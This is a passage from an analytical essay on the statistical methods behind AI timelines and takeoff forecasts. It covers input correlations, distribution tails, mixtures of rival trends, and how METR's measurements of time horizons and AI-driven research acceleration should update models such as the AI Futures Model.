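| −0.7 | 5.5 years | 3.3 to 9.2 years | 6% | under 1% |
| None | 5.5 years | 2.5 to 12 years | 16% | 5% |
| +0.7 | 5.5 years | 2.1 to 14.7 years | 21% | 10% |

The approximation introduces a small error. Without it, the interval for independent inputs is 2.3 to 11.6 years, and the median varies by about two months across the three rows.

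The median hardly moves because a positive correlation makes both fast and slow runs more common. The share of runs in which both inputs fall in their slowest tenths rises from 1% when the inputs are independent to nearly 5% at a correlation of 0.7. Correlation can have a large effect on the chance of early arrival. Changing it from 0 to −0.7 lowers the chance of arrival within three years as much as raising the median doubling time from 6 to 8.3 months.

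Correlation between two inputs matters most when they are about equally uncertain. If one has ten times the spread of the other, a correlation of 0.7 changes their combined variance by only 14%. But weak correlations add up in large models. Ten equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair give 2.8 times the variance of ten independent ones, so the spread on the logarithmic scale is 1.7 times as wide. Drawing many inputs independently is therefore a strong assumption, even if no single pair seems closely linked.

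Many programs let the user specify a rank correlation, which measures how consistently one input's rank rises with another's. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* describes a common way to impose one, devised by Iman and Conover. The program draws each input separately, generates a set of correlated scores, and reorders the draws so their ranks match those of the scores. Reordering changes how the draws are paired without changing any input's distribution.

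The coefficient does not fully describe how two inputs are related. Iman and Conover based their scores on the bell curve because this gave natural-looking, elliptical clouds of points, whereas correlating the ranks directly gave clouds that were pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends. Two clouds can have the same coefficient but contain different numbers of runs in which both inputs are extreme. According to OpenTURNS's *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a rank correlation of zero also does not prove independence, since one quantity might first rise and then fall as the other increases.

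### Correlations in the published models

Davidson specified correlations for the Full Takeoff Model and describes three as the most important:

- A strong correlation between the growth of spending in different areas of AI. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably does too.
- A medium correlation between the compute requirement for full automation and the effective-compute gap. If full automation needs a very costly kind of training, AI can probably do 20% of tasks with far less.
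- A medium correlation between a low compute requirement and fast growth in spending, because spending then starts from a lower base.

If high requirements tend to come with wide gaps, the date of full automation is less uncertain, because the two move it in opposite directions. But takeoff speed is more uncertain, because both lengthen takeoff.

Davidson, whose report Open Philanthropy published, thinks he set the correlations too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common. He adds that his inputs can never fall outside their low and high values, which makes extreme outcomes less common. Users of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* can test other rank correlations by editing a tab of the input spreadsheet.

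Discarding impossible draws can also create a correlation between inputs. Davidson redraws every input except the compute requirement whenever a draw implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Past training runs limit the gap to under 5.5 orders of magnitude if the requirement is 10^30 FLOP, but a requirement of 10^36 FLOP allows every gap in his plausible range. Low requirements would therefore go with narrow gaps even if he had specified no correlation.

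Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs to their model of a software explosion independently. This is harder to defend, because the initial speedup and the returns to software research, r, should both be low if a shortage of computing power for experiments severely slows research. In their simulation, about 6% of draws combine an initial speedup above 16 with an r above 2.1, the top quarter of each range. If the two inputs had a correlation of 0.7, about 15% would. Their figures for the most extreme progress could therefore be too low, even if every range is right.

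#### Does early arrival imply a fast takeoff?

In 17% of the AI Futures Model's runs, the feedback loop from research taste is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast. Among runs that reach a Superhuman Coder in 2027, the share is 35%. A run with a loop this strong is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to reach the milestone that year as a run with a weaker one.

The correlation that AI Futures Project specified between progress in coding and progress in research taste accounts for only part of the rise from 17% to 35%. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the Superhuman Coder, so early arrival would be linked to fast takeoff even without that correlation. Rerunning the model without it would show how much of the rise comes from each source.

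Kokotajlo was not sure that the link is real. He argued that if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have accumulated vast computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed may use it inefficiently. That would leave a lot of room for rapid improvement, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast.

Davidson's model gives the opposite result, because AI that is easy to develop leaves more room to increase spending during takeoff. The two arguments assume different reasons for AI arriving late. In Davidson's model, it arrives late largely because it needs a lot of computation, and by then developers are already using much of what exists. Kokotajlo's argument fits a future in which chips keep accumulating while researchers search for a missing idea. If both are possible, takeoff could be fast at early and late dates and slower in between. A single rank correlation would describe that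 pattern badly, and could even be zero.

The link between dates and takeoff speed also affects judgmental adjustments. AI Futures Project reports that Halstead thought the model was overconfident about an early Automated Coder and reweighted the simulated runs to match a more cautious distribution of dates. Each run keeps its own takeoff speed, so if late runs have slower takeoffs in the model, giving them more weight also slows the forecast takeoff, even though Halstead's doubts were only about the date. Halstead then adjusted takeoff separately, for other reasons.

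### Are the three anchors independent?

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors of the AI Futures Model (time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift) gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, which the team then calculated. The agreement made him slightly more confident.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the simplified uplift model's results when he set his uplift inputs.

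Hiding the results makes it harder to adjust an input until the date looks right, but the errors in the inputs can still be correlated. Someone who believes that AI is advancing quickly may choose a short doubling time for uplift, fast revenue growth and a low required horizon, even without seeing the date they produce.

The anchors also share parts of the model. They all rely on the same projections of computation and staff, which Halstead called somewhat rough and which the team had not updated since December 2025. If computation grows faster than projected, all three dates will be too late. Until August, the model also assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. According to AI Futures Project, this made its forecasts too early, and agreement among the anchors would not have corrected the error.

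A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of agreement. If three estimates have the same standard deviation s, and ρ is the correlation between any two of their errors, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

Averaging the three anchors improves accuracy less if their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the three are equivalent to only 1.5 independent estimates, and at 0.7, to 1.25. Nobody has measured this correlation for the anchors. One sign that it is high is that Kokotajlo's anchors agree closely, while the three forecasters' final medians range from November 2027 to January 2030. Those medians include adjustments made after the simulation, but they suggest that the date depends more on who chooses the inputs than on which anchor they use.

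Agreement among the anchors does not narrow the simulation's forecast, because the simulation combines them as a weighted mixture. If all three had identical distributions, the mixture would be that same distribution. A mixture treats the anchors as competing hypotheses, only one of which is right, whereas an average treats them as repeated measurements of the same quantity. Kokotajlo's extra confidence was therefore a judgment he added afterward, and he was sensible to keep it small given the correlated errors.

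### Adding up skewed delays

Correlation has a different effect when a model adds delays instead of multiplying inputs. The benchmarks-and-gaps version of the AI 2027 timelines forecast listed seven gaps between a high benchmark score and a Superhuman Coder. Lifland's medians for the six smaller gaps were 3, 6, 1.4, 1.7, 6.9 and 5.5 months, which add up to 24.5. The median time needed to close all six is longer than that sum unless the gaps rise and fall together perfectly.

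A lognormal quantity can be much further above its median than below it. Among six independent gaps, one or two will usually be long, and the short ones cannot make up for them. If each gap has, for illustration, a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, its mean is 1.65 times its median.

| Correlation between the gaps | Median total | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 35 months | Roughly 18 to 70 months |
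| 0.7 | About 27 months | 9 to 85 months |
| Perfect | 24.5 months | 7 to 88 months |

Here the choice of correlation changes the median by more than ten months. A higher correlation also widens the interval, making very short and very long totals more likely. Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 between their gaps. With the illustrative spread, adding up the medians would understate the median total by about three months at that correlation, compared with about ten months if the gaps were independent.

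The actual spreads differ from gap to gap. Lifland's interval for learning to work without outside feedback was 0.8 to 45 months. If this is an 80% interval, the logarithmic standard deviation is 1.57 and the mean is nearly 21 months, although the median is only 6.

The number of gaps also matters. Lifland could have treated the six gaps as a single obstacle with a median of 24.5 months. Dividing that obstacle into six independent parts raises the median total to 35 months, without any new evidence about how hard the work is. A forecaster who tries to be thorough by listing obstacles separately can therefore lengthen the forecast.

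The difference between two medians can mislead in the same way. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the Full Takeoff Model, gives median dates of 2038.3 for 20% automation and 2043.3 for full automation. These dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff in the same table is 2.9 years. Takeoff lengths are skewed, with a mean of 5.1 years. When a start date is very uncertain, adding a shorter, skewed delay makes the median date later by roughly the delay's mean. The comparison isn't exact, since Davidson's takeoff figures leave out runs in which full automation comes after 2100.

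### Lognormals, hard limits and mixtures

Distributions with the same median and 80% interval can still have different tails. The table compares three such distributions for the toy model's doubling time. Each has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 3 to 12 months, and each is symmetric on a log scale.

| Distribution | Possible values | 99th percentile | Chance of exceeding 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
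| Lognormal | Any positive number | 21 months | 2.1% |
| Triangular in the logarithm | 1.7 to 21 months | 17.6 months | 0.8% |
| Log-uniform | 2.5 to 14.3 months | 14 months | None |

A forecaster who only wants a median can ignore these differences. They matter for questions about rare outcomes, where forecasters also have the least evidence for choosing between curves.

In practice, modelers often do not match distributions this carefully. They choose a low and a high value, and the distribution they choose determines whether values outside that range are possible. Davidson and Houlden drew the initial speedup from a log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32. If they had instead used a lognormal with 2 and 32 as the ends of its 80% interval, the chance of a speedup above 6 would still be 60%, and the chance of one above 20 would rise only from 17% to 20%. But a speedup above 50, which is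 impossible in their simulation, would have a probability of 4.5%. Using a log-uniform distribution therefore has little effect on the forecast for three years of progress in one year, but it excludes the most extreme cases by assumption.

Davidson used a mixture of two log-uniform distributions for every input to the Full Takeoff Model except the compute requirement, whose distribution came from Cotra. Half the draws fall between the low value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the high value. This keeps the median at the best guess even when the range is lopsided. If a modeler's low, central and high values for a doubling time are 3, 6 and 24 months, the mixture has a median of 6 months, while a lognormal fitted only to the two ends would have a median of 8.5. The mixture's probability density jumps at the best guess, but this probably matters less than a wrong median.

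The low and high values have two conflicting definitions. Davidson says inputs never fall outside them, but the instructions Epoch AI published with the code describe them as 5th and 95th percentiles. If they are percentiles, at least one of ten independent inputs would fall outside its range in 65% of runs. Anyone who reruns the model should check which definition the program uses before comparing the tails of their results with Davidson's.

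A model's equations can also cut off a tail of its forecast, whatever the input ranges. The AI Futures Model cannot represent a feedback loop in which taste alone makes each doubling of uplift take less than half as long as the last. AI Futures Project calls this a limitation but notes that takeoff can still be very fast. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 8 months. The limit therefore excludes few outcomes that a planner would treat differently from those the model allows.

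#### Mixtures of rival trends

A mixture of two distributions can have two peaks, and its median may then fall between them, where there are few runs. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to METR's long-term trend, a doubling every 7 months, and its faster recent one, a doubling every 3.5 months, with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.15 around each. If the milestone is 11 doublings away, most runs reach it in about 39 or 77 months. The median is 54 months, although few runs give a value close to that.

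With such a mixture, a small change in the weights has a large effect on the median. Raising the weight on the faster trend from 50% to 60% lowers the median from 54 to 45 months, while lowering it to 40% raises the median to 67 months. If the forecaster instead used a single lognormal and moved its center in proportion to the weights, the same changes would shift the median by only about 4 months in either direction.

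The weights on growth curves mattered in the AI 2027 forecast because superexponential and exponential runs ended years apart. When a mixture has separate peaks, the dates under each trend are more informative than the overall median, because new evidence is likely to favor one of the peaks rather than the dates between them.

### How forecasters adjust the tails

Davidson changed the shape of his takeoff distribution most directly after running the simulation. To allow for sudden jumps in ability, he added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He gave about a 6% chance to a large jump around the human range, one worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer in general, which nearly cancels the first change at the median but makes slow takeoffs even slower.

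Lifland mostly moved probability out of the slow tail. In December 2025, he raised the chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year from 26% to 30%, and he raised the chance that it would follow within three years by much more. AI's help with making chips takes time to have an effect, so it should shorten slow takeoffs more than fast ones.

Halstead's caps of two, five and ten years, each applied to a quarter of the runs, leave takeoffs shorter than two years unchanged and reduce the probability of longer ones in steps:

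- the chance of exceeding any length from two up to five years falls to three quarters of its former value;
- the chance of exceeding any length from five up to ten years falls to half;
- the chance of exceeding ten years or more falls to a quarter.

If the model gave a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than ten years, the adjusted chance would be 5%. The six-month minimum likewise reduces the chance of a shorter takeoff by a quarter. These explicit rules make the judgment easy to inspect, but the limits are no better supported by data than Lifland's adjustment.

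### Giving some probability to "never"

A lognormal distribution, however wide, gives no probability to a wait that never ends, so a forecaster who thinks progress might stop has to add that outcome separately or use equations that allow it. If a share p of runs never finishes, the overall median is the time by which a fraction 0.5 ÷ (1 − p) of the other runs have finished. A 10% chance of never finishing added only six months to the toy model's median of 64 months, but a 30% chance would raise it to about 90 months, and at 50% or more there would be no median date.

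The upper end of an 80% interval is much more sensitive to the chance that the event never happens. A 10% chance of never is enough to remove it, because no date then has more than 90% of the probability before it. Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder is October 2070, which implies at most a 10% chance that it never arrives. If he gave never the full 10%, he would have no probability left for dates after October 2070.

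The Full Takeoff Model's *Monte Carlo analysis* page puts the probability of full automation before 2100 at 89%. In the other 11% of runs, it happens later or never, so the page gives the 90th percentile only as 2100 or later. Excluding those runs would move the median from 2043 to about 2041, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. The page also gives a mean date of 2051.5, which requires either leaving those runs out or giving them an arbitrary end date.

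Late dates also depend on how long the model's equations remain valid. AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, METR's time-horizon trend, which began in 2019 and sets the model's compute requirement, would be reliable until the early 2030s. The group runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but says the chance that reality diverges dramatically from the model grows with time. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the model's 90th percentile was 2062, about thirty years after the trend would stop being reliable under this rule.

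## How well does evidence pin down the inputs?

Researchers have measured, to some degree, three of the inputs that matter most to these forecasts: AI's time horizon, the pace at which AI improves, and the uplift that AI gives its developers. New studies of the time horizon and the pace of improvement, published in November 2026, supported the measured doubling time of the horizon. They also led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts sharply earlier, largely because of one assessment whose best evidence outsiders cannot see.

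### Time horizons

METR calculates time horizons by fitting a curve to an AI's success rates on 228 software tasks that take humans different amounts of time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The fit treats all these times as exact.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

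The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on the ratio of two horizons:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

An error that multiplies both horizons by 2.3 does not change their ratio. In a forecast, it shifts the starting point by log₂ 2.3 = 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. A 10% error in the doubling time also moves the forecast date by about five months if the wait is 54 months, as in Kokotajlo's test of a 4-month doubling time. Both shifts are small compared with the years that separate forecasts based on different growth curves.

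ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and METR would have underestimated the horizons of newer AI systems and overestimated the doubling time.

Errors that affect only the newest systems do not cancel out either. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the results for the best systems depend more on modeling choices. In March, METR (2026) estimated the main errors.

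| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower (0% to 60%) | About 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent systems |

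The second row shows how a few easy tasks can distort the result. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people minutes, which flattened its fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. AI timelines models use the 80% horizon, so this correction would make their forecast dates earlier, but doubling the starting horizon moves those dates by only about four months.

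Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that, among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The AI 2027 forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes, which is within this range. Some of the growth that forecasters measured around then may have come from the small differences in difficulty between these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

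Even a perfectly measured doubling time would not determine the shape of the growth curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's newer data that match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. That acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A curve can therefore fit better because of one change in method that may not happen again.

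Time horizons are also becoming less useful as new evidence. METR's series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used evidence from inside the company. METR employees spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29, working the combined hours of roughly 2.5 full-time workers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased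 models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

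That interval applies to one way of analyzing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

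#### A steeper trend or a jump?

A year of faster progress could come from a lasting change in the trend or from a single large improvement. Which one it was matters a great deal to a forecast, because only a lasting change would keep progress faster in later years.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models in METR's assessment rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. That view could be defended on public models alone. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

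It remains possible that there was both a one-time jump and a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, makes the slope 1.69 times as steep. The slope also depends on which models are included. It is about 35 points a year for the recent Opus models but 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. dprkay suspects that the current pace is about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that noise could explain part of the pattern.

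#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A timelines model needs an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused, since only that part feeds back into further progress. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

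The share matters as much as the total. The table multiplies the excess over the old pace by two possible shares. Half is roughly the lowest share consistent with "most".

| Analysis | Total acceleration | AI-driven, if half is due to AI | AI-driven, if 80% is due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
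| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

The AI Futures Project used 1.7, which matches the main estimate combined with an 80% share. METR considers the other combinations less likely, but several would have been much less unexpected under the group's model.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers compute for experiments a likely driver of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, which is a different quantity. Hiring is another possible driver. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor.

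An acceleration of this size has also happened before, with other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was contributing far less to research then. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of that one, but a near-doubling of the pace is not enough by itself to show that AI is responsible.

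#### What Anthropic removed

METR may have had good answers to these objections, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep competitors from using its confidential information to move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

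According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the missing material includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. Readers can check the 1.9 against a published graph but cannot check the 80%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it remained uncertain.

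### Keeping only the runs that match

In November, Lifland and colleagues filtered the AI Futures Model's runs, keeping only those that matched the estimate of 1.7.

This is a form of Bayesian updating, in which a forecaster revises the probability of each possible set of inputs according to how well it predicted the evidence:

P(inputs | evidence) ∝ P(inputs) × P(evidence | inputs)

In a simulation, the share of runs that use a given set of inputs represents the first factor on the right. Each set of inputs gives one figure for AI-driven acceleration in November 2026, so the second factor is 1 if that figure matches the estimate and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting the runs that don't match leaves the others in the correct proportions. Input values that lead to early acceleration are then more common among the remaining runs than before.

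Filtering works best when many runs match. Here fewer than 4% reached 1.7 in time, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. Out of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would remain, so sampling noise would be at least five times as large as in the full set. More runs would fix that, but the results would still depend on the tails of the input distributions. Forecasters usually have some evidence for an input's median, but the shape of its most extreme few percent often follows from the family of curves they happened to choose.

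#### Why the tails matter

In an invented example, a forecaster expects an index to rise by 15 points in a year, and it rises by 29. The forecaster had allowed for two sources of error, a lasting change in the trend and a one-off boost. Each error follows a bell curve centered on zero, and their sum has a standard deviation of 8 points. The chance of a surplus of 14 points or more was therefore 4%. Bayes' rule divides the surplus between the two sources in proportion to their variances.

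| Standard deviation of lasting change | Standard deviation of one-off boost | Surplus credited to lasting change | Expected rise next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 points | 3.6 points | 11.2 points | 26 points |
| 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 7 points | 22 points |
| 3.6 points | 7.2 points | 2.8 points | 18 points |

All three versions gave the surprise the same 4% probability and fit the new observation exactly. Their forecasts for next year differ because of the spreads the forecaster chose before seeing the data. If the result had been close to the expected 15 points, there would have been little surplus to divide, and the choice of spreads would hardly have mattered.

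In the AI Futures Model, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 could come from high coding uplift, good research taste, or a greater effect of either on research. Runs with different combinations of these inputs can pass the same filter but reach a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at different dates. The mix of runs that pass depends largely on how wide the forecasters made the distributions for these inputs in August.

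#### Treating an estimate as exact

Keeping only runs close to 1.7 also leaves out measurement error. Suppose the original forecast for AI-driven acceleration is a bell curve centered on 1.2, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and the measurement of 1.7 has a standard error of 0.3. The updated estimate is then about 1.44, roughly halfway between the forecast and the measurement. Values below 1.7 were much more common in the original forecast, so a reading that high is fairly likely to be an overestimate. This correction would be too strong if METR had already adjusted its figures for its own prior expectations.

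The surprising result is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and thinks the alternatives would have given it a 25% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only 59% confident in the model. Filtering the runs doesn't account for this drop in confidence, because every remaining run still uses the same equations.

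#### What the filter produced

Matching 1.7 alone gave a median of February 2027 for the SAR. When Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

The second condition has this effect, even though it is also a speedup, because a typical run that matched only the November figure had a smaller speedup in May and was therefore rising more steeply. Requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May removes many of these runs. The remaining runs still grow quickly, with the gain over the old pace rising from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a doubling every 3.3 months. Adding one uncertain measurement from only six months earlier therefore changed the forecast.

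### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November condition only | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027, depending on how much automation there was a year earlier |
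| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming that software progress can sustain its own acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods leave out the speedup from further automation, which should make their dates too late. The last method's date could be too early, because it uses self-reports and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several methods depend on the same company's data and the same view of its recent acceleration.

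The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because its surviving runs assume that AI has better research taste. In the median surviving run, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026, which somebody could test now. If AI's taste was worse than that, the model fits the acceleration using the wrong input, and the February date loses much of its support.

The forecasters made their own estimates rather than simply adopting that date. They all thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%.

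Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of this change but not its size. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, because past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date. Tadepalli objects mainly to the second forecast. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, and its findings don't show whether an AI that excels at such research would soon match top experts in other fields, where suitable training data may be harder to collect. The AI Futures Model assumes that an AI that excels at AI research would lead to one that matches those experts, through more AI research.

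### Why did the model miss?

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the equations, but described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate changes concerns coding by AI close to the level of an Automated Coder (AC).

The August value for uplift does look low beside what METR's estimate implies. Cotra worked this out in steps. Effective compute grows through software improvements and through larger training runs. If total progress doubles while training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference:

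speedup of software progress = 2 + (old growth from computation ÷ old growth from software)

If computation used to contribute 50% to 100% as much to progress as software did, software must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labor and computation matter equally, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much effective labor, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times implies a labor uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra raised this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

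Kokotajlo's August inputs had a coding uplift of 2, with the gain doubling every five months, which implies an uplift of only about 2.5 by November. Replacing that 2.5 with Cotra's 10 in the simplified three-input model, and keeping the other inputs, would leave 1.1 doublings before the AC instead of more than three and a half. This would move the AC's date from May 2028 to about April 2027. However, Cotra's figure covers all research labor, so it is not a direct replacement for coding uplift.

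The calculation also depends on the assumed balance between labor and computation. If labor has only a third of the influence, as Ho and Whitfill suggested, the same speedup in software requires a labor uplift of 8 to 27. We can therefore infer little about uplift from a measurement of overall progress without choosing an equation that connects the two.

Direct measurements have not filled this gap. METR (2026) found that its February uplift study had missed some of the developers keenest on AI and tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. The lower pay, $50 an hour compared with $150 in METR's earlier study, may also have discouraged some developers from taking part. METR expects this selection problem to get worse as AI improves.

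Some of the miss was avoidable. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Others had also been cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

### Evidence from work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about how AI performs on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

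Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, because METR's series had ended in May. Naam's method converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons and extends the relationship beyond the last measured systems, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Some internal tasks may also be impossible as stated. If 15% of them were, an AI would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even a highly capable AI could have a very short measured horizon. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

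A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not necessarily change a forecast. Lifland had set a long required horizon partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. The gap is more of a problem for a short requirement, such as Kokotajlo's in April, which was one year of work, or 2,000 hours, on METR's scale. If real horizons are 33 times shorter, that corresponds to about 60 hours of real work, and a company probably could not replace all its programmers with AI at that level. Raising the requirement 33-fold to compensate would add five doublings, or 20 months at four months each.

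Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted. If that continued, the doubling time on real work would be longer than the one in the models, and adjusting the requirement would not be enough to account for it. However, a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run trend.

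METR estimated Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam studied messier work at two other companies. Both findings can be right, because AI can improve quickly at well-specified tasks and still often fail at messier work. An SAR must do both, so Naam's data is a reason to expect it later than the November forecasts, unless faster progress on well-specified tasks soon carries over to messier work.

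### Is AI 2027 on schedule?

The AI Futures Project has another check that does not require running a model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. With data up to July, they revised this to about 75%, within the group's August range of 70% to 90%.

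The grade depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation did not reach the $500 billion predicted for June until October 2025. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

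The grade for the time horizon prediction depended heavily on which curve was taken as the prediction, even though the record of what happened was clear. Time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model adjusted to the scenario's pace, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous curve published with the scenario.

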